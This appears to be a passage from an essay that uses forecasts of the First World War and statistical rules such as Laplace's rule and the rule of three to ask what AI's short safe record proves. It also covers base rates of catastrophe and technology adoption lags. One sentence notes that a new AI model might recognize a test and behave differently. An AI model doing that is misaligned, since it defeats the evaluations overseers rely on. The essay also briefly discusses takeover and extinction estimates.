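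Engels's political predictions were less accurate. He thought it impossible to foresee who would win, but he was certain that the war would lead to the victory of the working class. Revolutionaries took power in Russia but failed in Germany, where he had most expected them to succeed. In *What Shall We Do in Case of War* (1891), he expected Russia to start the fighting and bet ten to one that France would attack Germany as soon as fighting began in the east. Germany did fight on two fronts in 1914, but it declared war on Russia and France first. Engels did not think the war was inevitable, and *Can Europe Disarm?* (1893) maintains that disarmament was possible and even fairly easy.

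Moltke was 89 when he gave his warning in 1890. He said no great power would accept defeat after one or two campaigns, because each was armed heavily enough to recover in a year or so and fight again. The next war, he said, might last seven years or thirty. The Spectator called this the most appalling prediction anyone had yet made about the next war, because people had hoped that wars between whole nations would at least be short. It added that the strain of waiting might go on for another twenty years, and it went on for 24.

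Moltke's successors did not plan for the war he described. By 1914 the German general staff was counting on defeating France in about six weeks.

Bloch went into far more detail than the others. He expected everyone to dig in, and thought a soldier would need a spade as much as a rifle. He used a calculation that 100 men in a trench could disable 336 of 400 attackers while they crossed 300 yards, so attackers would need about eight times the defenders' numbers. He predicted that a belt a thousand paces wide, which nobody could cross alive, would separate the armies. After terrible losses in the first battles, troops would stop attacking, and the side with more endurance would eventually win the stalemate.

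Bloch then asked how long societies could endure such a war. Keeping one soldier in the field cost about eight shillings a day, which would come to about £4 million a day for the five powers, or £1.46 billion a year. All European wars from Waterloo to 1878 had together cost about £1.25 billion. Without imported wheat, Germany would have no bread for 102 days of the year. Bloch expected hunger to reach the industrial cities first, where socialism was strongest, and governments to fall. He called war impossible, but he told the British journalist W. T. Stead that he meant it would be suicide, though nations might still try it.

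This prediction was less accurate than the literary scholar Charles Gannon suggests when he calls it an almost flawless forecast of the Western Front, in a remark quoted in an online edition of Bloch's *Modern weapons and modern war* (1900). Bloch expected generals to learn to stop attacking, but they went on ordering attacks for four years. He told Stead that armies would not run short of ammunition, but all of them did within months. He also underestimated the ability of modern states to keep going by borrowing, printing money and rationing food. Britain and France came through with their institutions intact. His prediction of hunger and revolution was accurate for Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany, but Germany also lost on the battlefield in 1918, and he had thought that battles could no longer decide a war.

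The novelist H. G. Wells paid more attention to weapons that did not yet exist. In his 1901 essay *War in the Twentieth Century*, he set out to predict the future of war from the increasingly powerful devices that science was giving soldiers. He expected armies to use aeroplanes as soon as someone built a successful one, which he thought would probably happen before 1950. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. He could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking. In a 1903 story, he described a war that stalls within weeks, until one side attacks with armoured vehicles. The first tanks went into action thirteen years later.

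| Forecaster | Scale | Form | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer, 1882 | Wrong about the trend | No forecast | No date |
| Engels, 1887 | Right about a war across Europe, too few soldiers | Right about length, hunger and fallen monarchies | No date |
| Moltke, 1890 | Right that great powers could absorb huge losses | Right that the war would be long | No date |
| Bloch, 1898 | Close on the first armies, too low for the whole war | Right about trenches, wrong about attacks ceasing | No date |
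| Wells, 1901–1903 | No figures | Right about aircraft and tanks, wrong about submarines | Aeroplane expected decades too late |
| Angell, 1910 | Expected heavy economic losses on both sides | No forecast | Declined to predict |

### Death rays and radio

Forecasters did much worse with electricity. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) collects predictions about electrical warfare to test its argument that people cannot easily foresee how a general purpose technology will affect war. One publication predicted in 1889 that engines would give enemy troops electric shocks of every kind, and another predicted in 1896 that destructive electric rays would revolutionize war. Gatling, who had hoped his gun would shrink armies, later thought that an electrical machine able to kill a whole army at the flip of a switch would bring peace. In 1911 the magazine *Technical World* predicted that in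 the wars of 1950, invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores and guns would be as obsolete as bows and arrows.

Electricity changed war mainly through communications, whose importance even experts misjudged. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, saw in the 1880s that warships would need complete electrical systems, and he praised the military telegraph. Yet in 1904, according to a later history that Ding and Dafoe cite, he wrote that radio had no military use at all. That same year, Russian operators jammed Japanese naval radio signals. By the First World War, fleets could hardly operate without radio, and the British were reading German messages to track submarines.

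The rumours persisted into the 1930s, when British officials worried that Germany had a death ray and consulted the physicist Robert Watson-Watt. He thought such a weapon unlikely, but told them that radio waves might detect aircraft. This led to radar, one of the most important military uses of electricity in the Second World War.

Ding and Dafoe attribute these mistakes to electricity's many uses, each of which depended on complementary technologies and on changes in how armies and navies worked. Their examples are not a random sample, because people enjoy collecting absurd predictions more than sensible ones. But the radio example is a serious one, because Fiske knew as much about electricity at sea as almost anyone.

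### Judging forecasts after the fact

Bloch had an easier task than the people who wrote about electricity. The rifles and shells he discussed already existed, and he could look up their range, rate of fire and how many fragments they produced. Moltke knew from experience how many men each power could mobilize. Engels followed military affairs closely, and Rasmussen (2020) notes in *Friedrich Engels on European disarmament* that several of Engels's late writings stress what modern technology would do in a war between militarized states. None of them inferred the size of the next war from the number of years since the last one. For AI, the equivalent would be studying what present systems can do and how people might use them together, though that method could still miss something like radio.

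We may remember these men only because they turned out to be right. Between 1871 and 1914, writers published hundreds of stories and tracts about the next great war. Most imagined a short war with a few decisive battles, and hardly anyone reads them now. With so many guesses, some were bound to look good afterwards. Moltke's record also looks worse when it includes his other warnings. In January 1887 he told the German parliament that war was certain if it rejected an army bill, as Reuters' *The European Situation* reported at the time. A few days later parliament refused to pass the bill as it stood, and no war followed, although a newly elected parliament passed it in March. Both of his warnings supported requests for more soldiers, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

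Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium partly weakens the objection. He finds almost no popular fear before 1914 that technology would destroy civilization. The nearest thing was the worry that coal would run out, which interested few people besides intellectuals. If predictions of industrial catastrophe were rare, people had fewer failed ones to forget. But he may understate how much people worried, since The Spectator wrote in 1890 that the next war would put civilization at stake.

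A better defence is that one can check a forecaster's reasons without waiting for the outcome. Readers in 1899 could test Bloch's claims about rifle fire and trenches against firing trials and the siege of Plevna. They would have found good evidence for those claims, and much weaker evidence for his claim that states would quickly go bankrupt. Readers could learn from such checks what a war would be like, but not whether or when one would come. Engels's warning, for example, had still not come true in 1913, 26 years after he made it.

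The wars fought in the meantime did not settle the matter. In 1904–1905 Russian and Japanese troops fought from trenches with machine guns and barbed wire, in battles that lasted for weeks, much as Bloch had described. But Japanese infantry often took the trenches, with heavy casualties, and Japan won within nineteen months. Many European officers concluded that determined attacks still worked. Bloch had lectured British officers in London on trench warfare in 1901, but Spears recalled in *The War of the Future* (1930) that it was a complete surprise when the Germans dug in after the Battle of the Marne in September 1914.

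## How much a safe early record can prove

Bloch studied rifles and shells, but most people who take comfort from a technology's record just count the years without a disaster. Statisticians have several ways to turn that count into a probability. Each assumes something different about the hazard rate, so the answers vary enormously, both for an observer in 1900 and for AI today.

### If the danger is the same every year

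The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate is constant but unknown. For this case, Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated in the eighteenth century that if something has turned out the same way on all n occasions so far, the chance that it will do so next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2) (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). After n quiet years, the chance of a catastrophe next year is therefore 1/(n + 2). Laplace initially treated every hazard rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one quiet and one catastrophic, so the estimate never reaches zero.

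The chance that several years in a row will be quiet is the product of the chances for each successive year. An observer in 1900 who counts from 1770 has 130 quiet years. The chance that the next year will be quiet is 131/132, the chance for the year after that is 132/133, and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the product over 45 years is 131/176, or about 74%. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 1945 is therefore 45/176, or about 26%. In general, after n quiet years, the chance of at least one event in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1).

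Historians could defend several starting dates for industry, and AI has the same problem.

| Observer | Counting from | Quiet years | Looking ahead | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | 188 | 45 years | 19% |
| 1900 | Watt's engine, about 1770 | 130 | 45 years | 26% |
| 1900 | First intercity railway, 1830 | 70 | 45 years | 39% |
| 1900 | Quick-firing field gun, 1897 | 3 | 45 years | 92% |
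| 2026 | Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 30 years | 30% |
| 2026 | Deep learning, 2012 | 14 | 30 years | 67% |
| 2026 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 30 years | 86% |

These figures are not forecasts. Before AI had any record, the same formula would have given 30/31, or 97%. Fourteen years without a catastrophe lowered that to 67%. The figure is still high because Laplace's starting point implies a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year, and a short record cannot do much to correct that.

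Tom Davidson, who has used similar methods to forecast AI progress, describes the problem in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*. In 2003, the rule would have given the Gherkin, a new London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. It would have given nuclear war the same chance in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb. People knew enough about buildings and governments to rule out probabilities that high. A longer report for Open Philanthropy makes the same criticism of using the rule to predict when someone will build AGI.

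Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-year chance from similar past cases, or from common sense if there are none. If that chance is one in M, then after n quiet years, meaning years without a catastrophe, the chance for the next year is one in n + M. If AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, the chance over the next thirty years would be 23% with no record and 21% after fourteen quiet years. For industry, the same 1% gives a chance over 45 years of 31% with no record and 16% after 130 quiet years. A record of 130 years can therefore halve the estimate, while fourteen years barely change it. The 21% depends mostly on the initial guess of 1%, and a guess of 0.1% would give about 3%.

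Davidson would start the count when the event becomes significantly more likely. The Gherkin, for example, could not collapse before it was built, so earlier years should not count. If there is no clear date, he suggests trying several and averaging the results. For industry, the best candidate may be the capability date of about 1897, but hardly anyone in 1900 could have known that a new period had begun. An observer would have needed something like Bloch's research to know which years to count.

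### Years, crises and computing power

The estimate also depends on the unit of time that counts as one trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. They have the same data, but the first started by assuming a 50% chance of an earthquake in a decade, while the second assumed a 50% chance in a year.

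Sevilla and Erdil solve this by dividing time into ever smaller pieces. After T quiet years, the chance of another t quiet years becomes T/(T + t), whatever the unit. The chance of an earthquake in the next decade is one half. AI's 67% rises only to 68%, because yearly trials were already fairly short. The correction doesn't help with the start date. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that their formula works badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

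Calendar time may also be the wrong thing to count. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide to Davidson's forecasts of AGI, covers versions of the formula that count researchers' working years or computing power instead. If the computing power used for AI doubled every year, next year's total would about equal that of all previous years combined, and the formula would give a 50% chance of the event next year. The same record gives 7% when counted in calendar years from 2012.

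For war, a more natural unit might be the diplomatic crisis. Europe's great powers came through four serious crises between 1905 and 1913 without a general war. Laplace's rule gives a one-in-six chance that the next crisis would end in one, and the July 1914 crisis led to the First World War.

### The highest danger a quiet record allows

An observer who doesn't want to guess a starting probability can instead calculate the highest hazard rate that the record leaves plausible. Surgeons do this with operations that have not yet gone disastrously wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a formula often known as the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. After 100 operations without a disaster, the risk per operation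 could still plausibly be as high as 3%, because at that risk a surgeon has about a 5% chance of a clean run of 100.

An observer in 1900 with 130 quiet years could put an upper limit of 2.3% a year on the risk of catastrophe. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe over 45 years is 65%, so the observer could rule out very little about the coming half-century. Counting AI's record from 1956 gives a limit of 4.3% a year, or 72% over thirty years. Counting from 2012 leaves too few years for the formula, which Eypasch and colleagues restrict to samples of more than thirty, but an exact calculation gives a limit of 19% a year. At that rate, a catastrophe within thirty years would be almost certain. After four crises that ended peacefully, the risk of war could still be as high as 53% per crisis.

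This kind of limit is not an estimate, so it would be wrong to say that AI has a 19% chance of causing a catastrophe next year. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on events that have never occurred in the available data, warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in further calculations. It also notes that different starting assumptions, each meant to express ignorance, can lead to conflicting advice. A common alternative to Laplace's assumption puts more weight on hazard rates near 0 and 100%. It lowers the chance for the observer in 1900 from 26% to 14%, and for AI since 2012 from 67% to 43%. The paper recommends using whatever one knows about the subject.

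### If the danger grows

The history of industry suggests that the hazard rate was not constant. Steam power could not supply a mass army in 1790 but could in 1890. More destructive weapons may make governments less willing to start a war, so the chance of catastrophe need not rise in proportion to their power. But a rising hazard rate is at least as plausible as a constant one.

A simple model of this makes the cumulative hazard, the sum of the yearly hazard rates so far, proportional to t^k, where t is the technology's age in years. If k is 1, every year is equally dangerous. Each time the technology's age doubles, the yearly danger doubles if k is 2 and rises eightfold if k is 4. The chance of no event by a given age is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the cumulative hazard.

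Suppose industry had an 80% chance of getting through its first 130 years without a catastrophe. The cumulative hazard in 1900 is then 0.223, whatever the value of k. By 1945 industry is 175 years old, or 1.35 times as old. With k = 1, the cumulative hazard is also 1.35 times as large, which adds 0.077 and gives a 7% chance of catastrophe between 1900 and 1945. With k = 4, it is 3.28 times as large, which adds 0.51 and gives a 40% chance.

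The table does the same for AI, assuming a 99% chance of fourteen quiet years and looking thirty years ahead.

| k | Yearly danger when age doubles | Industry, next 45 years | AI, next 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | 7% | 2% |
| 2 | Doubles | 17% | 9% |
| 3 | Rises fourfold | 27% | 26% |
| 4 | Rises eightfold | 40% | 62% |

The 80% and 99% are invented, and so are the values of k. But within each column, every row makes the quiet record equally likely, so the record alone gives no reason to prefer one row to another. Fourteen quiet years of AI, for example, can't show whether k is 1 or 4. The range is wider for AI because the forecast looks thirty years ahead, more than twice AI's age so far, while an observer in 1900 was looking ahead only about a third as far as the record went back.

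The danger from AI might also arrive in a single step. A reader commenting on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* distinguished state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from step risks, which come with a particular transition. Nuclear war is a state risk because each year with large arsenals brings some danger. The commenter regarded AI as a step risk, so it would be wrong to extrapolate from a yearly rate. If the danger comes from building a machine more capable than people, the years before anyone builds one don't count as trials.

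### Three explanations for a quiet start

Bayes' theorem shows how much a safe early record should change someone's mind. We start with a probability for each hypothesis and multiply it by the chance of seeing that record if the hypothesis were true. We then divide each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

A new technology might never become dangerous, might be dangerous at once, or might become dangerous only once it is mature. Suppose these three hypotheses start out equally likely. If the technology is never dangerous, a quiet start is almost certain, say 99% rather than 100% because an unrelated disaster could still occur. If it is dangerous at once, a quiet start needs luck, say 20%. If it becomes dangerous only once it is mature, a quiet start is nearly as likely as for a safe technology, say 95%.

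| Hypothesis | At the outset | Chance of a quiet start | After a quiet start | After quiet years at maturity as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never dangerous | 33% | 99% | 46% | 81% |
| Dangerous at once | 33% | 20% | 9% | 3% |
| Dangerous once mature | 33% | 95% | 44% | 16% |

The quiet start mainly makes early danger less likely. It also raises the probability of late danger from 33% to 44%, because the probability taken from early danger is split between the other two hypotheses, "never dangerous" and "dangerous once mature." Those two remain almost equally likely, since they predicted almost the same early record. Someone who began by giving early and late danger a 10% chance each would end up slightly above 10% for late danger.

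The last column covers the case where the technology has also spent a long period at maturity without a catastrophe. If a dangerous technology would have had only a 20% chance of getting through that period without one, the probability that the technology is safe rises to 81%. Years without a catastrophe are good evidence of safety if they come from a period when a dangerous technology would be expected to have a different record from a safe one. Industry had almost no such years by 1900. Whether AI has had any depends on what one thinks a mature AI would be able to do.

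### The peace since 1945

The longest lull in full-scale industrial war has lasted since the Second World War. Political scientists call it the long peace and have argued for decades over whether it reflects a lasting change. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

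| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars were about half as frequent after 1939 as before. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) simulated how often chance alone would produce such a lull. He kept the date of every war but gave each one a size drawn at random from the whole list, and repeated this many times. About 62% of the simulated histories were at least as peaceful as 1940–2003, and about 11% had a period as violent as 1914–1939. So the lull could easily be luck, with no change in the causes of war since 1823.

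Clauset then extended the simulations into the future. If large wars continue at the post-war rate, the lull will not be statistically significant until about a century after 2003. Even with no large wars, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. His original paper put the wait at 100 to 140 years, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Confirming that the rate of large wars has halved would therefore take 160 to 200 years of post-war data. A model that accounted for which countries fight and why might need less data, as Clauset acknowledges in Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*.

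If nothing has changed, he estimates a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. This estimate depends heavily on the Second World War itself, the only one of the 95 wars on the list that was that large. At the average rate, about 52 wars start in a century. If each has a one-in-95 chance of being as bad, the chance of at least one such war in a century is about 42%.

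Clauset's results are also evidence against a sharply rising hazard. The list covers most of the industrial age, and he finds the number and size of wars consistent with a process that stayed the same throughout. He calls this a profound mystery, given how much populations, governments and weapons changed. But a test that would need more than a century to detect a halving of the hazard could also miss a doubling. The list also leaves out civil wars and civilian deaths, so it omits most of the war deaths of 1914–1945.

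Other statisticians have found changes in the same data. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, 2019) searched for dates when the sizes of wars shifted, without choosing the dates in advance. They found shifts around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and in 1994. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (*Statistical sightings of better angels*, 2020) modelled wars of every size instead of concentrating on the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely turning point.

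If the shift around 1910 was real, an observer in 1909 with perfect statistics on every war since 1823 would have had data from a period unlike the one that followed. If it wasn't, the world wars were extreme results of the same process that produced earlier wars. Statisticians still disagree about which is right, even with another century of data, so fourteen years of data probably can't settle the same question for AI.

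### Base rates

Another approach is to estimate how often catastrophes of any kind occur, instead of studying one technology. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Events that kill 10% are about a tenth as common, at 0.2% a year, which gives a 5% chance in 25 years. Records of earlier centuries are poorer, so the true rates may be higher.

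Steinhardt notes that every event on the list is a war, famine or epidemic. None of the many new technologies has caused a catastrophe by this definition, which he takes as a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk from AI. But the Second World War, which killed about 3% of the world's population, is classed as a war in his data, so none of its deaths are attributed to the factories and railways that supplied it. Anyone who classifies catastrophes by their immediate cause will almost never attribute one to technology, and the same would have been true in 1946, just after that war.

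He still adds ten percentage points to the 5% estimate for AI over the next 25 years, because AI can copy itself, as a disease does, and might learn to coordinate in large groups, as armies do. This increase reflects his judgment about what AI resembles rather than the count of past events. He also asks whether calendar years are the right measure, since the world economy has doubled about as many times since 1900 as in the previous nineteen centuries. He doubts that catastrophes have kept pace with growth, but has not analysed the question in detail.

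In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff counts inventions instead of years. He lists past inventions that might have seemed threatening, none of which has wiped out humanity. His estimate of the chance that the next such invention will do so ranges from 0.6%, if he counts about eighty inventions separately, to 6%, if he groups them into about seven broad categories. He stresses that these results depend heavily on the starting assumption, because nobody has ever observed a human extinction. Nobody ever could, so a record without extinction is weaker evidence than a record without wars.

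Critics call this sort of argument reference-class tennis, because each side can keep choosing past cases that suit it. Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise is still useful for showing which comparisons would support a high or low estimate. His estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six, and they are highest when he compares AI with the effect of humans on other species.

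### When a safe record is good evidence

Experience still has value. Engineers rely on it every day, and so do defenders of OpenAI's policy of learning from use. Their best reply is that the hazard rate can fall as well as rise, because people find faults and fix them. In the formula for a changing hazard, a falling rate means k is less than 1. With k = 0.5, the chance of catastrophe in the 45 years after industry's 130 quiet years is only 3.5%, half the figure for a constant hazard. The equivalent for AI over thirty years is below 1%.

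Steam boilers exploded often in the first half of the nineteenth century and killed people each time, so nobody could overlook the problem. In the 1850s mill owners in Manchester formed an association to inspect them. Its inspectors learned where plates corroded and valves stuck, and lessons from one boiler applied to the next. By 1900 a good safety record was sound evidence that a well-inspected boiler would not explode. That evidence depended on three conditions, any of which can fail.

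A safe record is good evidence only if the system stays much the same. A surgical procedure or a single model of airliner can do so for years, as can an AI model that its developer leaves unchanged and people keep using for the same tasks. Every use then adds to the record, which makes it far more informative than a count of years. After a million uses without a particular failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about three failures per million uses. At a billion uses a day, that limit would still allow 3,000 failures daily. Once the developer replaces the model, or connects it to bank accounts or laboratory equipment, part of the record comes from a different system.

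Faults also have to appear early, while the damage is small. This holds for frequent errors with quick, visible results, such as a wrong diagnosis that a doctor can check. It fails when damage builds up unseen. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two of them broke up in the air in early 1954 because repeated pressurization had cracked the metal. Each had made around a thousand flights, and every safe flight had weakened the cabin. It also fails when a fault appears only under conditions that have not yet arisen. For example, a system of alliances and mobilization plans might work through four crises and collapse in the fifth.

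Finally, a repair to one system has to work in the next. The Comet's failure taught engineers how to test cabins for fatigue, and later airliners benefited because they used similar metals under similar pressures. Turning an AI model's past failures into tests, as OpenAI did, works if new models fail in the same ways as old ones. It works less well if a new model can recognize a test and behave differently, or has abilities nobody thought to test for.

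Ordinary faults in AI products often meet all three conditions, at least between major releases, but a war between states that use AI meets none of them. Weapons change between wars, the first serious failure may itself be the catastrophe, and a government cannot fix flaws in its rivals' plans.

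## Whether AI's delay would be shorter

Counting quiet years treats a year of AI as equal to a year of steam. That is fair only if the inventions, factories and trained people needed to make AI so destructive take about as long to build up as they did for steam. People who expect AI's effects to come slowly usually cite electricity, which took decades to change factories or navies. People who expect them to come quickly point out that newer technologies have generally spread sooner after their invention than older ones did, and that AI may speed up research.

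### Electricity in the armed forces

Ding and Dafoe study electricity because it is the standard example of a general purpose technology and people often compare AI with it. They argue that such a technology changes armed forces through many mostly small improvements in different branches, and seldom through one decisive weapon. It also makes civilian industry more productive, so a country at war can build more of everything. Both effects come late, because people have to learn new skills and reorganize their work before the improvements add up.

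Militaries began using electricity almost at once. Engineers had a practical dynamo, which turns motion into electric current, by 1871. French troops had already used electric searchlights during the siege of Paris, and the British navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s. This eventually let one officer aim and fire all of a ship's heavy guns together, but only about half of the British battle fleet had such a system by 1914, four decades later.

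Radio followed a similar course. British warships first carried it in 1900, and by 1914 the navy had a patchy worldwide network. Aircraft radio worked badly throughout the First World War, and Germany did not equip its whole air force with it until 1938. Radar relies on the reflection of radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz demonstrated in 1888, but radar became important only in the 1940s. The American office that coordinated wartime science spent $128 million of its $457 million budget on radar and ways to defeat it.

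Adoption was often slow even when the equipment was available. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to make it part of normal operations, because senior officers feared that orders from shore would weaken their authority at sea. It also kept losing its trained electricians to better jobs in industry.

Electricity's effect through industry was also slow, and very large. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Electrified factories could mass-produce complicated machines, including aircraft. Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year.

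Ding and Dafoe compare this with the submarine, which had few civilian uses and needed few specialists. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. In September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in little more than an hour, killing nearly 1,500 men.

Russia kept up with Britain in submarines but fell far behind in electrical communications. One of the two main Russian armies in the Tannenberg campaign of August 1914 had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans learned its marching orders from radio messages and captured about 100,000 men. Ding and Dafoe blame the poor communications on Russia's weak electrical industry, which relied on foreign suppliers for essential parts. Russia had acquired railways and modern guns within a few decades of starting to industrialize, but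 it could not import a profession of electrical engineers as easily.

The evidence covers one technology and one pair of countries, and Ding and Dafoe accept that nobody can generalize far from it. The two things being compared also partly overlap, since submarines of the time ran on electric batteries under water. Still, the comparison gives a good reason to expect a weapon with one purpose to spread faster than a technology with hundreds of uses.

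### A projection for the 2050s

In 2021 Ding and Dafoe applied electricity's timetable to AI. Deep learning took off in the early 2010s, and electricity needed about forty years to show large effects, so AI might not have large military effects until around the 2050s. They thought other analysts had confused rapid progress in the technology with rapid adoption by armed forces. A 2017 report they criticize recommended that the US Defense Department rethink its spending on aircraft and ships because of what AI might do within ten to twenty years.

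The projection depends on what counts as the end of the delay. Ding and Dafoe date the end of military electrification to the Second World War, about seventy years after the dynamo. The same interval would put that stage for AI in the 2080s. They also allow that adoption in general may be speeding up, which would make the date earlier.

Armed forces have started using AI since then. The American military's Project Maven, which began in 2017 as software for picking out objects in drone video, helped choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. In Ukraine, both sides have flown drones that can follow a target by themselves for the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. These uses fit the theory fairly well, because they improve existing work such as watching, aiming and sorting information.

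None of this refutes a date in the 2050s, because the projection concerns the largest effects rather than the first ones. Electricity was also fourteen years old in 1885, counting from the dynamo, and it already lit harbours and fired naval guns. If most branches of a large army depend on AI by the mid-2030s, that would be better evidence that the timetable based on electricity is too slow for AI.

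Catastrophe may come before gestation ends, though, because a general purpose technology does not have to be mature before a terrible war breaks out. When the First World War began, about half the ships in the British battle fleet still could not fire all their heavy guns from a single trigger, and radar was decades away. Ding and Dafoe also accept that some military AI will have little connection with civilian industry. A program that breaks into enemy computers might spread as submarines did, with a small trained staff and no need to reorganize the army.

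### Better models and slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about the civilian economy, because a new AI method has to be turned into products that people then adopt before it changes much. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they give decades of gradual change as their median expectation but don't assign probabilities.

Their forecast doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some readers took this as support for the forecast, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* said they had misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough should not count against the forecast. Capabilities could improve very fast while air traffic controllers, for example, kept using mid-twentieth-century technology, as they do now despite its obvious drawbacks. Only figures on actual use, not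 benchmark scores, can settle the argument.

Those figures are mixed. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in late 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. That is much faster than electric motors spread through factories after 1899. But a firm can count as a user if a few employees rely on a chatbot, whereas the electrical figures measure how much of the machinery ran on electricity. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes people's adoption of generative AI as so ordinary that it is boring.

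Narayanan and Kapoor have become more interested in one possible exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build better AI systems. In September 2025 they thought it mattered little, because the main limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended their framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as an example. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

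In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization that will measure AI's progress towards self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They report that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, but that when they first ran an open-ended test, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

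Kapoor and colleagues still think that people and organizations will set the pace, but they don't regard the obstacles as permanent. Even if AI finds new drugs quickly, clinical trials will still take years, and they ask whether regulators could speed up the trials, perhaps by doing some testing on computers. This slightly weakens the case for a long delay, because an obstacle lasts for decades only if nobody manages to remove it, and many people will have reason to try.

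### Shorter waits for new technology

Economists have found that the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, has shrunk a great deal. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries.

Records rarely show when a country first adopted a technology, so adoption dates are inferred from the shape of later growth in its use. Use rises steeply at first and then levels off, so a country whose curve is already fairly flat must have started early. For steam and motor ships, invented in 1788, the estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

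The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country was 47 years. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries studied, while personal computers and the internet took less than fifteen years. On average, the lag shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. That rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so adoption began speeding up long before computers.

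Comin and Hobijn note that this trend cannot go on forever. If the lag was a hundred years for a technology invented in 1788 and shrank by 4.3 years per decade, it would reach zero for one invented around 2020. A lag that shrinks by a constant percentage never reaches zero. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo fitted a percentage decline to a larger set of 31 technologies, including recent ones.

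| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanized cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

By their estimate, the lag falls by about 1.1% for each year later a technology is invented, from roughly 120 years for an invention of 1779 to 9 years for one of 2012. For advanced economies alone, it falls by only 0.7% a year, from about 52 years to 11 over the same period. This fivefold drop is probably the better guide, because the great powers that fought the world wars were mostly early adopters. Neither fitted line matches the newest technologies closely, since the shorter lag for all countries than for advanced economies in 2012 would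 mean that poor countries now adopt inventions before rich ones do.

The data also exaggerate the speed of recent technologies. A country that took twenty years to adopt a technology invented in 2009 could not appear in figures that end in 2023, so the slowest adopters are missing. The 4G figures count people within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it, and phone companies could extend that reach by putting new equipment on towers they already had.

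AI resembles 4G in that respect, because it reaches most users through phones and computers they already own. Steam had no such network in 1769. But solar power and electric cars, though recent, have had lags as long as those of nineteenth-century technologies. A war fought with AI would also need much new hardware as well as software.

### A century of research in ten years

Adoption lags show how fast people take up a technology once it exists, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's prediction in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is about how fast new technologies arrive. They predict a century's progress in a decade, and think this acceleration could begin before 2030.

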